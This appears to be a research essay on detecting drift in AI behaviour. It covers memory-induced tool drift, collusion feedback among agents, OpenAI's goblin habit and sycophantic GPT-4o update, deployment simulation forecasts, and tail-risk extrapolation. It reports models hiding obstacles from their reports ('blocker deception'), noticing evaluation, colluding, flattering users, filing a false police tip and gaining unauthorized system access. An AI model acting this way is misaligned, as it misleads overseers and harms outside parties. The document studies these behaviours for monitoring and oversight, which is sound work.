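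If honesty in some model consists of several loosely related directions, a push along their average could make the assistant less honest about code and more honest about money, and no single value weight w would describe that change. Dong and colleagues did get a fairly consistent shift when they steered models toward acting, so whether a single weight is enough probably depends on the value and the model.

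### Agents that change as they work

An agent's stored memories can have much the same effect as steering. In one experiment from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, memories of a user's private habits, such as impatience or thrift, shifted the activations of Llama-3.3-70B in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or cheap. In 66 tasks, these memories led the model to choose a worse setting for a software tool. Steering the model in the opposite direction restored the correct setting in 49 of them.

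The researchers also varied the size of the push by changing how many of the memories were about impatience while keeping the total number the same. They then gave the models 21 professional tasks in which haste would be a mistake. With no memories about impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both got about 7% of the critical settings wrong. When a quarter of the memories were about impatience, Gemini's error rate jumped to 88%, and it rose only to 89% when all of them were. GPT-5.4's error rate rose steadily to 31%.

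Each memory set held only about half a dozen entries, so a quarter means one or two memories. Gemini seems to have treated impatience as either present or absent, since almost all the settings that could flip had done so by the first measurement. GPT-5.4's thresholds were spread out, and most lay beyond the strongest push in the experiment. The tasks were identical, so the same situations can have clustered thresholds in one model and scattered ones in another. A warning system that works for GPT-5.4 might give no warning for Gemini.

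The researchers had rewritten these tasks over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible, so the figures don't measure how often memories cause trouble in ordinary use.

Gemini's jump also shows that a sudden change doesn't require feedback. The memories were fixed and each task took a single turn, so no flip could cause another. A tipping point reported in a study may therefore have occurred without feedback.

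*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that learn from their own experience can pass a point after which misconduct reinforces itself. Establishing this requires evidence that earlier flips made later ones more likely. Accelerating change is not enough, because any S-shaped curve speeds up on its way to the middle.

In Han and colleagues' first experiment, an agent solved math problems and could pay extra to use a coding tool. The tool was often necessary for hard problems but usually a waste of money on easy ones. They first gave each agent up to five easy problems. They then measured how often it used the tool on hard problems while it could still see its earlier choices and rewards. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, the original Qwen3-4B, and two versions of Qwen3-4B with extra training to use the tool when appropriate, one trained on pairs of better and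 worse answers and the other by reinforcement learning.

| Easy problems seen first | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, trained on answer pairs | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% | 45.9% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 49.7% |
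| 5 | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% | 47.1% |

Tool use fell sharply in the three Qwen models, and as a result the reinforcement-trained one solved fewer hard problems, with accuracy down from 59.2% to 45.2%. But the decline doesn't look like tipping, in which each unaided success makes the next one more likely and so speeds up the decline. Han and colleagues place the steepest drop for the Qwen models between two and three easy problems, but in their own figures it comes earlier for all three models. For the reinforcement-trained model, the first easy problem lowered the logit of tool use by 0.64, and each later one lowered it by between 0.24 and 0.38. If the model had been tipping, those steps should have grown.

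Han and colleagues also decided how many easy problems each agent saw, so the agent's behavior did not affect the size of the push. An agent that has seen only easy problems may reasonably expect the next one to be easy too, so it could stop using the tool without changing how it weighs cost against accuracy.

Their collusion game gives much better evidence of feedback. In each of three rounds, eight agents decided whether to collude. If enough colluded, each colluder's capital grew by a fifth; otherwise it shrank by a fifth. The other agents' capital stayed the same. An agent should therefore expect to gain by colluding if it thinks success is more likely than not. After each round, every agent learned what the others had done.

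When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, the collusion rate rose from round to round. When it needed six or eight, the rate fell, often to nearly zero by the last round. The agents knew the required number from the start, which could explain different starting rates, but not easily why the rates then moved in opposite directions. More likely, the agents learned from whether collusion had just worked. One recorded game also suggests this. Five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, and two that had held back then cited those five in their reasoning. Seven colluded in the second round and all eight in the third.

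Training against collusion made agents less likely to collude at the start. With four colluders required, the starting rate was 76.8% for the original Qwen3-8B, 57.1% after training on answer pairs and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. If the agents chose independently at those rates, at least four of the eight would collude in the first round about 98%, 78% and 31% of the time. Reinforcement learning roughly halved the starting rate, but would cut the chance of initial success by about two-thirds. Neither kind of training stopped the rate from climbing afterwards. The starting rates are rough, since each is consistent with only 56 decisions, or one group of eight agents in each of the game's seven versions.

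In a third experiment, eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some told to push it up and the rest to push it down. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent's proposal didn't move the number in its assigned direction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini mostly kept to their roles at first, and violations increased faster from about the third round. In the original Qwen3-4B, most of the increase came right after the first round. The agents read one another's arguments, so some may well have copied what they saw. But a proposal to leave the number alone also counted as a violation, and such proposals are to be expected once a negotiation has settled.

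Researchers could measure the feedback more directly by giving agents an invented record of the previous round. In the collusion game, they could tell otherwise identical groups that two, four or six agents had colluded, then compare the groups' next choices. The slope of that response would give the feedback strength, k, which they could use to estimate whether the group is close to the point where a jump becomes possible. The same method would work for the mathematics agents, using an invented record of tool use.

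Even then, the collusion result would carry over only to some kinds of misconduct. Its feedback arises because, in the game, colluding benefits an agent only if others join in. An assistant doesn't need partners to hide that it skipped a test, so hiding one mistake doesn't make hiding the next more rewarding in this way. The rule would apply if a second agent reviewed the first one's work and both did better when the reviewer let mistakes pass.

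## What deployed systems have shown

In real use, nobody controls how hard a model is pushed or records its answers after each step. Developers usually learn that a model's behavior has shifted when users complain or when someone thinks to measure it. Few such cases are public, and the most detailed accounts come from the developers themselves.

### A habit that grew over several releases

The best-documented gradual change is a harmless verbal habit, ChatGPT's use of metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit began with Nerdy, a personality that users could select. OpenAI trained Nerdy by rewarding playful, nerdy answers, and unintentionally gave high scores to creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers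 to the same problem.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, though it may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked to add them to the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level still didn't look alarming, and months passed before anyone found the cause.

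With GPT-5.4, users and employees noticed a bigger rise in mentions of goblins, and OpenAI investigated again. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere. Sampling only Nerdy responses could have revealed the habit with about one twenty-seventh as many checks as sampling all of ChatGPT's responses.

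The habit also spread beyond Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. Because both rates were low, they also moved nearly the same distance on the logit scale. A single drifting weight would produce this pattern in two groups of situations whose thresholds have the same spread but different centers. If that is what happened, the Nerdy responses were further along the same curve, and counting mentions in them would have given early warning of the rise elsewhere.

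Feedback probably contributed to the rise too. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5. It doesn't estimate how much this contributed.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped because the setting was gone, so the drop was not evidence that the model itself had changed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the mentions.

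OpenAI made its first fix about four months after the first measurement, which was too late because GPT-5.5's training had already started. Four months would have been plenty of time if OpenAI had only needed to act before goblin mentions reached a harmful number.

A rise in how often a model mentions goblins is about as easy to detect as a change in behavior can be, because a text search can count the word and the model has no reason to avoid it when somebody is watching. Hidden mistakes are much harder to find, so a similar rise in concealment would presumably take longer to notice. The goblin case shows that a reward meant for one small setting can change behavior elsewhere, and that people can measure a rise months before they understand it. It doesn't show that a value weight drifted, because mentioning a goblin doesn't require the model to trade one consideration against another.

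### An update that changed behavior within days

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a much faster change. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and the update had reached all of ChatGPT by Friday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

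The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The worked example shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose thresholds center on 1.0 with a spread of 0.1, w starts at 0.4, and each of three changes raises it by 0.2. Any one change alone raises the aggregate rate from 0.25% to 1.8%, which a tester might overlook or accept, but all three together raise it to 50%.

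OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just taught the model to get good ratings. A larger test of the same kind would only have made the update look safer.

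For ChatGPT's users as a whole, w moved almost overnight, so there was no gradual rise to notice. Yet OpenAI corrected this change within days and took months to correct the goblins. Sycophancy was a more serious problem, which surely helps explain the difference. But an abrupt change is also easier to notice, since anyone can compare Friday's answers with Wednesday's. People have more time to respond to a gradual change but less reason to look for it, which weakens the claim that gradual change gives warning.

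### Replaying real conversations

Both discoveries depended heavily on people noticing something odd. Williams and colleagues describe a method, Deployment Simulation, that can measure a new model's behavior before release by replaying old conversations with it. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

A grading model checked the new model's responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use, while an automated audit searched for new kinds. After release, Williams and colleagues ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

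OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were more than ten times as large, including the factor of 21 for GPT-5.4's use of its browser as a calculator. If s/v is 10 weeks, an error of a factor of 1.5 in a low rate shifts the forecast date for reaching any later level by about four weeks, and a factor of 21 shifts it by about 30. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

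It takes much less work to forecast that every rate will stay the same as in the previous release. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 but was no more accurate overall. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less.

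That split makes the simulation look better than it should. The error of a no-change forecast is the size of the change, so sorting the categories by how much they changed puts all of that forecast's worst misses in the first group. A fair coin would also land heads in at least 8 of 11 tosses about one time in nine. And a team doesn't know before release which categories will change.

The results on direction are better evidence, because a forecast of no change can be accurate most of the time but can never predict a rise. Among disallowed-content categories with large changes, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right in 7.

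To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations are the same, any difference from its original behavior must come from the simulated environment or from chance. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The main study covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations and leaves out Codex, where an assistant is more likely to face something like the report-or-hide choice. Replaying an agent's work is harder, because one task can involve hundreds of commands, and an unreleased model could do damage if it ran them on live systems. So Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the code and a record of the original session. They did this for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.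 When a third model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the forecasts, which showed it to be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

People outside a company can do a rougher version of this with public data. Estimates based on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. That is better than chance, but an outside group would struggle to detect a small rise this way.

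Even with private data, the method gives one reading per release, and the graders measure only what they are told to measure. The method could probably have predicted the rise in goblins from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but only if someone had chosen to count them.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable sample. To forecast these, Jones and colleagues extend the line that they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts. If p is the probability that a prompt produces the bad behavior, the prompt's score is

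−ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They plot each of the ten scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, then extend the line to shares too small for the sample to contain.

On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the share of prompts falls tenfold. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behavior, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The last three rows of the table extend the line.

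| Share of prompts at least this risky | −ln p | Chance of the bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

If a service receives a million such prompts, about one of them should therefore work at least 25% of the time, even though the riskiest prompt in the sample worked only about 1% of the time.

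The method assumes that very high scores become rarer at a roughly exponential rate. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in a sample, gives three basic shapes for the distribution of the largest value. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which suits scores with normal or logistic tails. A straight line will eventually overestimate risk if scores have a hard upper limit, and will underestimate it if the tail is heavier than exponential.

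The assumption worked fairly well in tests on requests for dangerous information. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. But the line depends on only ten prompts, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

A small, separate group of dangerous prompts would be a bigger problem. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 contains a cue like the request for a Python string that brought out misalignment in GPT-4o. A sample of 1,000 prompts would include none of these about 82% of the time, and the line would then describe only the tail of the ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and forecast prompts from the same source, and did not test what happens when users change what they ask or attackers adapt to the model.

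To track drift with this method, a team would have to repeat the sampling for each new version and check whether the line had moved toward higher risk.

### Two tests that got worse

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol tend to leave known obstacles out of their reports, which is close to the report-or-hide example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But the omissions, such as not mentioning a missing file that had blocked the work, became more common in two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, calls this "blocker deception" and covers it in a separate section.

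A single overall score could easily have hidden this change. If two tests out of 20 get 10 points worse and the rest stay the same, the average falls by only one point. OpenAI saw the change because it had tests for this failure, whereas it had none for sycophancy in 2025.

These tests compare one release with another, so they don't show whether the change was gradual. They may also understate the change, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation, according to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes.

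OpenAI released both models and added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. As with the goblins, instructions in one product don't change the model's parameters, so developers who use the model elsewhere may still get the original behavior. Anyone who monitors only Codex will see a lower rate of omissions than those developers do.

### Records nobody had checked

Sometimes the evidence already exists and nobody has looked at it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several cases in which its Claude models did things they shouldn't have on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

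Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. On a page about a killing, Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street listed there, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

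So the tip is poor evidence of a change in values, and it did little damage because the police website marked it as spam. But it shows how long a record can go unread. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Claude submitted the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and the police heard about it nine days after that, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable." During that time, Anthropic had the transcript and the police had the tip in their records.

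A search can also miss incidents because it doesn't cover all the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases where Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

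Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic published the result on September 9, almost three weeks before it discovered the police tip, which it considers a less severe kind of incident.

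Each day of such a delay shortens the lead time by a day. In the worked example with a drift of 0.01 a week, suppose the first revealing record appears when the aggregate rate reaches 1%, and a team takes 72 days to read it. With a threshold spread of 0.1, the team still has about 36 of its 46 weeks before the rate reaches 50%. With a spread of 0.03, it has about three and a half of its 14 weeks left. With a spread of 0.005, the assistant is already hiding half of its mistakes eight weeks before anyone reads the record.
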